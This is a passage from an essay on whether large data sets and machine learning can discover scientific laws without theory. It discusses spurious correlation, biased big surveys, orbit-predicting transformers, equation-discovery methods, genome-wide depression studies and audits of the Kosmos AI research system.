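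More data can make the problem worse if it adds variables, or better if it adds cases. With 100 cases, the strongest of the 499,500 chance correlations would typically be about 0.45, which many researchers would take for a discovery. With 20,000 cases, it would be about 0.03. Goldblum and colleagues similarly calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-back cases, there is a more than 99 percent chance that the chosen model's error on further cases from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. A very wide search is therefore not a mistake in itself, and Kitchin's complaint about data dredging applies mainly to searches that nobody corrects or checks.

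These calculations treat the cases as independent, which is an assumption about the world. Neighbouring counties share their weather, for instance, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 unconnected ones. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, warn that in complex systems events influence one another and extreme values are common. Normally, four times as much data halves the error of an average. For statistics that depend heavily on rare events, they estimate that halving the error could take 256 times as much.

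### Regularities that have to be there

Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo make a broader argument using Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough collection, however it is arranged. For example, a record might show 1 for each year a bird count rises and 0 for each year it falls. The eight-year record 11001100 contains no three evenly spaced years with the same result. A ninth year must create such a triple, because a 1 would match years 1 and 5, and a 0 would match years 7 and 8. Every other nine-year record also contains at least one such triple. A record must cover at least 1,132 years to guarantee six evenly spaced years with the same result.

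Calude and Longo argue that any large enough database must contain regularities simply because of its size, and conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. Succi and Coveney cite this as proof that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as the amount of data grows.

Such regularities must exist, but they need not last. Suppose the count rose in years 1, 5 and 9, and someone predicts another rise in year 13. If the counts go up and down at random, the prediction has a fifty-fifty chance of being right, and a few more such predictions would show that the pattern was luck. The theorems also apply to data full of real causes, so they can't show that a given database contains none. The claim about "most" correlations depends on the fact that nearly all possible databases are random, but scientists don't pick their databases at random from all possible ones,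 so the reply to Wolpert's equal weights works here too. Calude and Longo still have a good case against Anderson's "Correlation is enough", at least for correlations that nobody has tested again.

### A biased sample of millions

New data won't expose a false result if they have the same bias as the old data. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) calculated how large a random sample would need to be to give estimates as accurate as those from a biased sample.

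Suppose a survey records a fraction f of a population. Let G be a person's answer, and let R be 1 for people the survey records and 0 for everyone else. The average answer in the survey is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). If ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of G, then

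error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is exact. A simple random sample of n_eff people has an average squared error of about σ²/n_eff, as long as it is a small part of the population. Setting that equal to the square of the survey's error gives the effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ [f/(1 − f)] / ρ²

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together might have reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. By comparing a large election survey with the result, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With f = 0.01, dividing f/(1 − f) by 0.005² gives about 404, so the 2.3 million answers would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as roughly 400 answers from a random sample.

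In an evenly split electorate, a correlation of that size arises if 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05 percent of everyone else does. The polls would then put his support at 47.5 percent instead of 50. For a sample that large, the standard formula would give a margin of error below 0.1 points, but a realistic margin is about 5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data from a biased sample makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

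Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey alone, since R is 1 for everyone in it. An analyst needs outside information, such as the election result or the record of similar surveys.

A random sample of 400 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within about 5 points in a country of any size, so Succi and Coveney misread Meng when they take him to have shown that reliable conclusions require data on more than half the population. Data on half the population can be no more accurate than that sample if ρ, the correlation between being in the data and the quantity measured, is 0.05. But Meng doesn't dismiss large data sets. He compares a survey of 1 percent of the population, in which 60 percent respond, with administrative records covering 80 percent. The records give the more accurate estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's.

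### The vaccine surveys

Meng and others had an unusual chance to measure ρ for Covid-19 vaccination, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the counts with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses in each round, overestimated it by 14 points. The Axios-Ipsos poll, with about 1,000 responses, was off by 4.2 points. In April, a week of responses to the Facebook survey had given an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

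The formula could not have failed this test, because it is algebra and the researchers calculated ρ from the errors. The test could still show whether real surveys have correlations large enough to matter, and two of these clearly did. The official counts may be somewhat wrong, but even a 10 percent error would not explain a gap of 17 points. Small surveys aren't automatically better, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys the researchers checked also missed the official figure.

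The Facebook survey's organisers had said that it was meant for comparing places, times and groups, and that its overall levels should be treated with caution. This defence only partly holds. The survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31, though this rose to 0.78 by May.

Part of the error came from who answered the surveys. People with no more than a high-school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 39 percent of adults but only 21 percent of the Facebook sample, even after its organisers adjusted for age and gender. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. To choose the right adjustments, an analyst has to know who answers surveys and who gets vaccinated.

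### Assumptions that are not theories

A pollster who draws names at random and gets an answer from everyone needs no theory of why people vote or get vaccinated, because the random draw keeps ρ close to zero for any question. The Bonferroni correction requires only the number of tests, and a preference for simple patterns works about as well for airline delays as for advertising. Someone who holds the end-of-theory view could therefore accept all of this mathematics and still say that no theory of the subject is needed, but they could not say that the data are enough by themselves.

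That position is hardest to defend for the kind of data that started the debate. The people who report birds to eBird are not a random sample, so an analyst has to know something about where birdwatchers go and what they overlook. Forecasts have a similar difficulty, because nobody can randomly sample events that haven't happened yet.

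## Does a model that predicts well discover the law behind the data?

Planetary motion is a good test case because physicists already know the law behind it. Researchers can train a network on orbits and check whether it has learned that law or only how to predict the orbits.

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If a is half the ellipse's longest diameter and e measures how stretched it is, the planet's distance from the sun is

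r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

where θ is the planet's angle from its closest approach. Anyone who has tracked a planet for long enough can fit the ellipse and continue the curve, using another of Kepler's rules for the timing.

Isaac Newton's law gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ as F = G m₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the law also says how the planet's motion will change. If M is the sun's mass, Δt is a short interval and positions are measured from the sun, then

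next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − GM Δt² × current position / r³

Suppose GM is 1, the interval is 0.2, and a planet circling at distance 1 has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law of gravity both predict an ordinary orbit. If another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse and Kepler's curve would no longer predict its path, but an astronomer could add the second star's pull to Newton's calculation. Newton's law also covers moons, tides and cannonballs.

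### Ten million simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also finds the laws Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Language models work with tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. This produced about 20 billion tokens of training data.

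In solar systems the network had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new and smaller task. They supplied the true gravitational force at 1 percent of the points in our solar system's orbits, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law behind these predictions, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't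 include distance. The researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it returned Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from one network's predictions on the same set of test systems, so they are very unlikely to have followed five different laws. More likely, the predictions followed no short formula, and the search returned whichever formula best fit each sample.

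### What the network treats as the same

Vafa and colleagues' main test, which they call an inductive bias probe, is more general. They look for a trained network's inductive bias in how it extrapolates from a few examples.

To use this test, researchers first specify the state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next according to the theory they are testing for. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. If the network has learned the state, its copies should give similar predictions for inputs that share a state and usually different predictions for inputs that don't. In 100 such tasks, the orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers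 for very similar ones.

The researchers also tested networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tests. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

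Another result in the same paper is more favourable to the networks. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the one already trained on Othello was right 96 percent of the time and the one without that training 75 percent. So the Othello-trained network had learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even though its probe scores were no better than an untrained network's.

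### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit network had learned some physics and that the fine-tuning used to test it destroyed that knowledge. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers fitted to match a known quantity. In 50 test sets from outside the training conditions, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the network's own force predictions after fine-tuning. A linear probe applied to the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing of those positions.

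They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. With so little variety, the network could lower its error on those examples while losing information about speed and distance. This could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the strange formulas less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues say the stars in those 10,000 systems had a range of masses.

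Vafa and colleagues had also pointed out that a probe can find a quantity in a network's internal numbers even if the network doesn't use it. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe adds a 1/r² term to a leftover term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. They have good evidence that the network contained rough information about force, but much less evidence that it contained Newton's law.

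### A hundred past positions or two

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed and try to find out why. They first blame the division of coordinates into bins. At the start of training, bin 3,500 is no more connected to bin 3,501 than to any other, and the network has to learn from the data that the two are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe for position reached an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network that represents the planet's position this imprecisely cannot compute its distance from the sun accurately, let alone the force. Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

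That caused a new problem, because the network forecasts many steps ahead by using each prediction as an input for the next, and small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

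The network still didn't learn Newton's law. When it could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. When the researchers restricted it to two past positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse's properties.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
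| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The ellipse-like network also predicted better. Prediction errors fell as the network's memory grew longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. Two slightly wrong positions give a poor estimate of a planet's velocity, while a curve through 100 positions averages the errors out. A researcher who chose between these networks by their error on held-back orbits would therefore keep the ellipse-like network and discard the force-based one, even though the force is the law behind the orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force would do better in conditions far from its training data.

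### Is a short memory a theory?

The assumption that the future depends only on the recent past is much weaker than a theory of gravity. It includes nothing about mass, distance or attraction, and it holds equally well for a pendulum or a cooling cup of coffee. It limits how the variables can be connected, so in Pietsch's terms it is internal theory, but only a very small amount.

The memory length of two is harder to defend as theory-free. Liu and colleagues chose it because Newton's mechanics determines acceleration, so the current position and the one before it are enough to calculate the next. Someone who had never heard of Newton could try every memory length from 1 to 100, but would need a reason other than accuracy to choose two.

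Two positions are also enough only because GM was 1 in all of their simulated orbits. If the sun's pull varies from system to system, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, a network needs at least a third position to work out how strong it is. With GM fixed, the only difficult part of the calculation is the term for the sun's pull. A network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something equivalent to that term, so it isn't surprising that a probe finds the force in the network.

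Outside physics, the assumption can be false. This year's count of a farmland bird may depend on chicks that starved three years ago or on insecticide that has built up in the soil, and nobody could infer either from the last two counts.

Liu and colleagues also admit that a probe requires researchers to know in advance what to look for. They could look for force because Newton had already defined it. The 2024 paper *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* partly removes this limit. Its network selected its own two variables for a gravity problem, which were combinations of the distance between the bodies and its rate of change. But people could recognise these variables only by comparing them with quantities they already knew.

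### Searching for the equation directly

Some methods produce an equation instead of a network that someone has to interpret. In symbolic regression, a program builds formulas from variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It scores each formula for accuracy and brevity, then alters and recombines the best ones.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a network to predict each body's acceleration, then searched for a formula that matched the part of the network that computed the force between two bodies. The program tested more than 100 million candidates, and its highest-scoring formula had the same form as Newton's. The researchers had not supplied the masses. Once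 they replaced the network's force calculation with the formula, they could estimate the masses with an average error of about 1.6 percent.

Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and his third, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. They assumed that the law is the same everywhere and in every direction. They say that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions of this kind. The data depended on theory too, because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The result is still impressive, because it shows that a program can find the missing law when people provide the rest of the mechanics.

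In this case the law also predicted better than the network, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Lemos and colleagues obtained an exact formula, while the network with two past positions had only an approximation of the force, applied to noisy inputs.

A faster method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), starts from a list of terms that might appear in the equation. *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) introduced it with the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air circulation with three variables, x, y and z. The program calculates how fast each variable is changing and finds the weighted sum of terms that best fits each rate. It deletes the terms with small weights, fits the rest again, and repeats until only a few remain. For the Lorenz equations, a list made up of a constant, the three variables, and their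 squares and pairwise products gives 30 possible weights across the three equations, and the true equations need only seven.

*BINDy* (2024) states that the method assumes the user has listed suitable terms, the equation is a weighted sum of them, and most of the weights are zero. These are strong assumptions for orbits. A list of squares and products of the coordinates doesn't include a pull that weakens with the square of the distance, so the program could not find Newton's law unless someone had added the right term. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) warns that recordings that are too short or too widely spaced can also lead to the wrong equations, and recommends using physical knowledge to limit the list when data are scarce.

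Even the law for falling balls is hard to recover from data. In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) filmed balls dropped from a bridge about 35 metres high and applied SINDy to ten of them. When they fitted each ball separately, most of the equations wrongly included a term for height. When they required all the balls to share the same terms, the program correctly kept only a constant for gravity and a term for speed. But the gravity constants ranged from 6.7 to 9.8 metres per second squared, when all should have been 9.8, and in several equations the air pushed the ball downwards.

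On this evidence, a researcher with no theory might conclude that gravity pulls differently on basketballs and golf balls. Galileo is said to have proposed that everything falls with the same acceleration, but de Silva and colleagues doubt that he could have reached that idea from such measurements alone. He had to decide that the differences between objects came from the air and were not part of the law. SINDy recovered the equations almost perfectly from simulated drops without noise, so the program was not the main obstacle.

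The examples so far all have known answers. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that symbolic regression has also produced a new formula, which uses the mass of nearby structures to predict the concentration of dark matter in a simulation.

### A swinging lamp

The strongest recent evidence that prediction alone can teach a law comes from video-generating networks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*) further trained six of them on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They rewarded the networks only for matching the videos, not for obeying any equation.

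A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. The lamp's period is 7.1 percent longer when it starts at 60 degrees than when it starts at 10. This effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement in the training clips. The researchers then tested the networks on a new case, a lamp released at various angles with no earthquake. After seeing two seconds of true motion, five of the six networks reproduced the longer period of wider swings.

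The networks did much worse when they had to start from a single picture of the lamp held at 60 degrees. Only one network reproduced the effect, in three runs out of four, and another left the lamp hanging motionless in the air. Li and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a law and still fail to follow it because it misjudges the starting state. This fits Liu and colleagues' diagnosis that the orbit network could not read positions accurately from its bins.

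Li and colleagues count a law as learned if a network's predicted motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. This is a reasonable standard, but the choice of new cases matters a lot because a network can pass one such test and fail another. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes networks that generated roughly correct motion, but with energy that varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories. The ratio is a little misleading because true energy hardly varies, but the error is still large enough for a physicist to notice.

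### Good fits and hidden laws

Language models can now propose, test and revise equations, and their training already includes a lot of physics. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 118 problems from current research. With real data, the models had to find a formula that predicted held-back results, and the researchers separately scored whether it met the scientific requirements stated in the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50 percent. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

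For the other half of the test, the researchers changed the structure of each published formula, for example by adding a term, and hid the result in a simulator where the models could choose which experiments to run. All fourteen models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a material, but none found the complete altered version. GPT-6 did best, recovering the whole hidden law in 42 percent of the problems, while the average across models was about 12 percent. On the 46 problems whose published formula no model could produce from memory, GPT-6 still recovered the hidden law in 39 percent, so its success did not depend much on remembering the formula.

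## Which hypotheses have come from data, and how good were they?

In the tests with hidden laws, somebody always knew the answer. Researchers would rather have a search that finds hypotheses nobody had thought of, and that hold up on new cases. Such a hypothesis would come from the data in the weak sense, even if researchers had used theory to guide the search. Genetics has the longest record of these searches. It also has a record of the alternative, because geneticists spent years testing genes they had chosen on the basis of theory.

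### Genes for depression

Studies of twins and families attribute about 37 percent of the variation in people's risk of major depression to inherited differences. In the 1990s, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers chose a few "candidate genes" to study that seemed likely to matter. An obvious choice was the gene for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells, because serotonin plays a part in many theories of depression. Researchers compared how common a particular version of the gene was in people with and without depression.

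By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes this way. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written that year, found that few groups agreed. When researchers pooled the studies of 26 genes, seven genes passed the usual 5 percent significance test. Chance alone would produce one or two, so this looked like a modest success for theory.

The earlier findings mostly failed to replicate in 2019, when geneticists registered an analysis plan and then retested 18 of the most popular candidate genes in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they could test the variant that earlier studies had focused on. Only one variant showed a link with depression, on one of eight measures, and its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. The 16 included five of the seven genes from the pooled studies, and none of those five showed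 a link. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes did.

Supporters of candidate genes had often explained inconsistent results by saying that a gene matters only for people who have suffered trauma or hardship. The geneticists tested this too and found no such effects. Researchers still report such interactions, for example between single genes and exercise. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a systematic review, describes many of them as biologically plausible but calls it unlikely that any one common variant has a large effect that holds across studies.

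In a genome-wide association study, researchers search the whole genome instead of choosing which genes to test. At each of a million or more places where people's DNA commonly differs, they test whether one version is more frequent among people with depression. Because the genome contains roughly a million independent common variants, they use the Bonferroni correction to lower the usual p-value threshold from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁸, and accept only links below it.

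*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, was then the largest genome scan for depression. It compared 688,808 people who had major depression with 4,364,225 who did not. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome, 293 of which had no previously known link to depression.

Findings from these scans also hold up fairly well in people who took no part in them. The consortium repeatedly left out one group of participants, built a genetic risk score from everyone else and applied it to the missing group. Among people of European ancestry, the score accounted for 5.8 percent of the variation in risk. That is far too little to diagnose anyone, but chance associations would have accounted for almost none. Single associations are harder to confirm. When the geneticists in the 2019 study checked the 16 strongest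 results of an earlier scan in a separate sample of about 115,000 people, they confirmed only three. They had expected to confirm between two and seven because the effects are so small.

The comparison is a little unfair to theory because candidate-gene studies were often tiny. The typical sample in the research on genes and life events was about 350 people, and a genome-wide scan of that size would have found nothing either. The retest in large samples is a fairer comparison, and in it the genes chosen by theory did no better than other genes.

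One of the 18 candidate genes, *DRD2*, which codes for a dopamine receptor, had the strongest signal of any gene in the 2025 scan. A random pick of 18 genes would include the strongest one only about once in a thousand tries, so the theorists deserve some credit. But the candidate-gene studies gave no reliable way to tell *DRD2* from the other 17.

### What the scan assumes and what it leaves open

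Geneticists still need a good deal of theory to run a scan. They have to decide who counts as depressed, and they have to adjust for ancestry. If a variant is common in a group that doctors diagnose more often for social reasons, the variant will seem linked to depression even if it has no effect on it. But geneticists don't have to assume which genes matter, so in Pietsch's terms the theory is nearly all external.

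Biology also makes these results easier to interpret than those of most searches. People inherit their DNA before they can become depressed, so depression cannot have caused the variant. The list of candidate variants is also nearly complete, at least for common ones. A shop searching its receipts has neither advantage, which is a reason to doubt that every field will repeat the success of genetics.

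The mechanism behind an association still has to be found. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to pass from parent to child together, so an association usually identifies a region without showing which variant in it matters or which gene that variant affects. The consortium found strong evidence for a specific variant in only 24 cases. It used several methods to connect regions to genes, and the methods mostly identified different genes. Even for *DRD2*, one ranking method gave a neighbouring gene, *NCAM1*, a slightly higher score.

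Encouragingly, the genes that antidepressants act on appear among the associations more often than expected by chance, although the program had no information about antidepressants. But the scan cannot show what most of the regions do. The threshold selected the associations worth keeping without a specialist's help, but specialists are still needed to turn them into an explanation of depression.

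### Mugshots that people could describe

Researchers who study behaviour have no fixed list of possible causes, and part of their work is putting those causes into words. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews attempts to do this, including a 2024 study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial.

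Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether the defendant would be jailed. The model's predictions are calculations on pixels, which don't give people a hypothesis they can discuss. To get one, they used another program to create artificial faces and gradually change them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, while leaving other features alone. They then showed people pairs of these faces and asked what was different.

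They used the answers to name a feature the model was using. They then made new pairs that matched on that feature but still differed in the predicted chance of jail, and asked again. In this way they found that "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" defendants were more likely to go free.

Those are real hypotheses, stated in plain language, and other researchers can check them against data from other courts. But they don't show that judges respond to the face itself. A well-groomed defendant may have more money or a better lawyer, or may have been sober when arrested, and the judge could know any of this from other sources. Giving judges identical files with different photographs would help settle this.

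The people who described the faces did not need to know any law. The researchers had relied on expertise earlier, when they suspected that a photograph might influence a judge and designed a way to find out how. The features came from the data, but the researchers chose to study faces first.

### Finding the gap in a theory

Economists can also search for cases that an existing theory gets wrong. Drew Fudenberg and Liang did this in 2019 with games in which two players choose at the same time. Under a simple theory, each player treats the opponent's moves as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average payoff. A machine-learning model predicted people's choices better, so they looked at the games where the model was right and the theory was wrong.

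In those games, people were avoiding risk. Suppose one option pays 10 or 0 depending on the opponent, while another always pays 4. The theory predicts that players will choose the first option, which averages 5, but a cautious player takes the sure 4. Once Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted as well as the machine-learning model and continued to do well on new games. That is a good result for a hypothesis found in data, but risk aversion was already a standard idea in economics. Someone who had never heard of it might have looked at the same games and seen nothing in common.

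To decide whether such a search is worthwhile, economists need to know how much a theory is missing. Liang describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best possible error)

The baseline is a naive guess, and researchers often estimate the best possible error with a flexible machine-learning model. If the baseline error is 100, the best possible error is 40 and the theory's error is 82, the theory achieves 18 of the 60 possible points of improvement, so it is 30 percent complete. In 2022, Hirasawa and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people learn in a repeated game was about 30 percent complete. They examined which inputs the machine-learning model relied on and saw that players were sorting their moves into two classes and avoiding repeats within each class. Adding this pattern to the theory closed the gap between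 its error and the model's. For some other problems, such as how people value simple lotteries, existing theories are already nearly complete, so there is little left to find.

A program can also look for choices that a theory rules out. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, says that people weigh the value of each prize by its probability. Someone who prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000 must therefore have

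u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

where u is the value that person puts on the money. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 shows that the same person must prefer a 25 percent chance of $3,000 to a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Many people choose the opposite. Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan built a program that searches for violations like this. It found several that economists had taken years to notice, along with others that nobody had recorded, and experiments confirmed that people do violate the theory in those cases. The program had to start from the theory, since a violation is only a violation of something.

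### When theory supplies the structure

In 2021, Peterson and colleagues used machine learning to test an existing idea, prospect theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people misjudge probabilities as well as valuing prizes subjectively. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of u(z) × p, where u(z) is the value a person places on prize z and p is the probability of winning it. Prospect theory replaces p with π(p), the weight that people actually give that probability.

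Researchers usually have to guess formulas for the utility function u and the probability weighting function π, so a theory can fail because of a bad formula. Peterson and colleagues instead had a neural network learn both functions from people's choices. With the learned functions, prospect theory predicted new choices slightly better than expected utility theory did, and better than prospect theory did with the usual formulas. Psychologists had proposed prospect theory, and the data showed that it improved accuracy slightly.

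Theory can also help when prediction is the only aim. In 2017, Plonsky and colleagues used programs to predict choices between lotteries from the prizes and probabilities alone. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in average payoff, reduced the error by more than 70 percent. Adding thirteen measures based on earlier research, including measures of regret, cut the remaining error by 37 percent, to less than a fifth of the original. A flexible program could in principle have learned all of these measures from the prizes and probabilities, but it would have needed much more data.

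Liang concludes that human expertise is still essential for turning a program's output into a hypothesis. She suggests that large language models might take over some of this work, because they can put a pattern into words, but warns that being trained on the existing literature may limit the explanations they can offer.

### A program that reads 1,500 papers

Several systems now propose hypotheses from a data set and test them without help. One is Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in 2025. A scientist gives it a data set and a broad goal. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature, adds the results to a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. Over a run of up to 12 hours, it runs about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers, then writes three or four reports.

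Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists did their own analysis or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| What the statement rests on | Statements checked | Accurate |
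|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the data | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| The literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |

Of the three, interpretations are the closest to hypotheses about why something happens, and they were the least reliable. There were only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 77 percent.

The most interesting of the seven case studies concerns ageing. Alzheimer's disease affects some neurons in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex early and spares similar neurons elsewhere. Kosmos compared gene activity in the two groups in mice of different ages. One gene was more active in the vulnerable neurons and became less active with age. Kosmos then tested whether related genes made up for the loss, but found that nine of them had also become less active.

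These genes produce flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fatty molecule on the inside of a cell's membrane. When the molecule appears on the outside, immune cells treat it as a signal to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases, so the molecule appears on the outside and immune cells eat them. The researchers who had collected the data had not thought of this.

They found the same pattern in mouse data from another laboratory, though the changes were smaller, and a similar trend in people with early signs of Alzheimer's. So the decline in these genes is probably real. The rest of the explanation is much less certain, because these checks measured gene activity and did not show immune cells removing neurons for this reason. Only part of the hypothesis, the decline of the nine other genes, came from the data, while the connection between flippases and the signal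 came from published biology.

Other case studies contain mistakes that a specialist would catch. In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos attributed one gene's effect to a DNA variant that disrupts a particular binding site, but current databases list no such site at that position. In a diabetes study, it checked five genes against several databases of gene regulators and based part of its explanation on a link with a p-value of 0.042. With that many comparisons, one such link could easily arise by chance.

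### An outside check

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about radiation and cancer. They compared each one with the results random genes would give.

One hypothesis from Kosmos was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. Across four cell types, the correlation was instead negative (−0.40), and about 76 percent of random gene sets gave a correlation at least that strong in either direction. Nusrat and Nusrat go too far in calling the hypothesis false, because data from four cell types could not have settled the question. Even a perfect ranking in either direction would arise by chance one time in 12, so Kosmos should not have presented the hypothesis as a finding.

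Another hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict when prostate cancer would return. The set ranked 248 patients by risk better than about 98 percent of random gene sets did. But many random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as widely, and Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis uncertain.

They count the remaining hypothesis as a partial success. Kosmos had named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One did no better than a typical random gene. The other, *CDO1*, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched it.

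However, Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data in which Kosmos had found the gene. If Kosmos had searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, any gene it chose would look exceptional beside a random one. Kosmos may have chosen *CDO1* partly for its known biology, in which case the result means more. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they ran their checks on existing data, and only tests on new cell lines can show whether the correlation is real.

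### Searching for surprises

Kosmos needs a goal, but the system in *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) is designed to choose its own questions. It looks for results that would change a language model's answers about whether a hypothesis is true. It asks the model several times before running an analysis, and then asks again after giving it the result.

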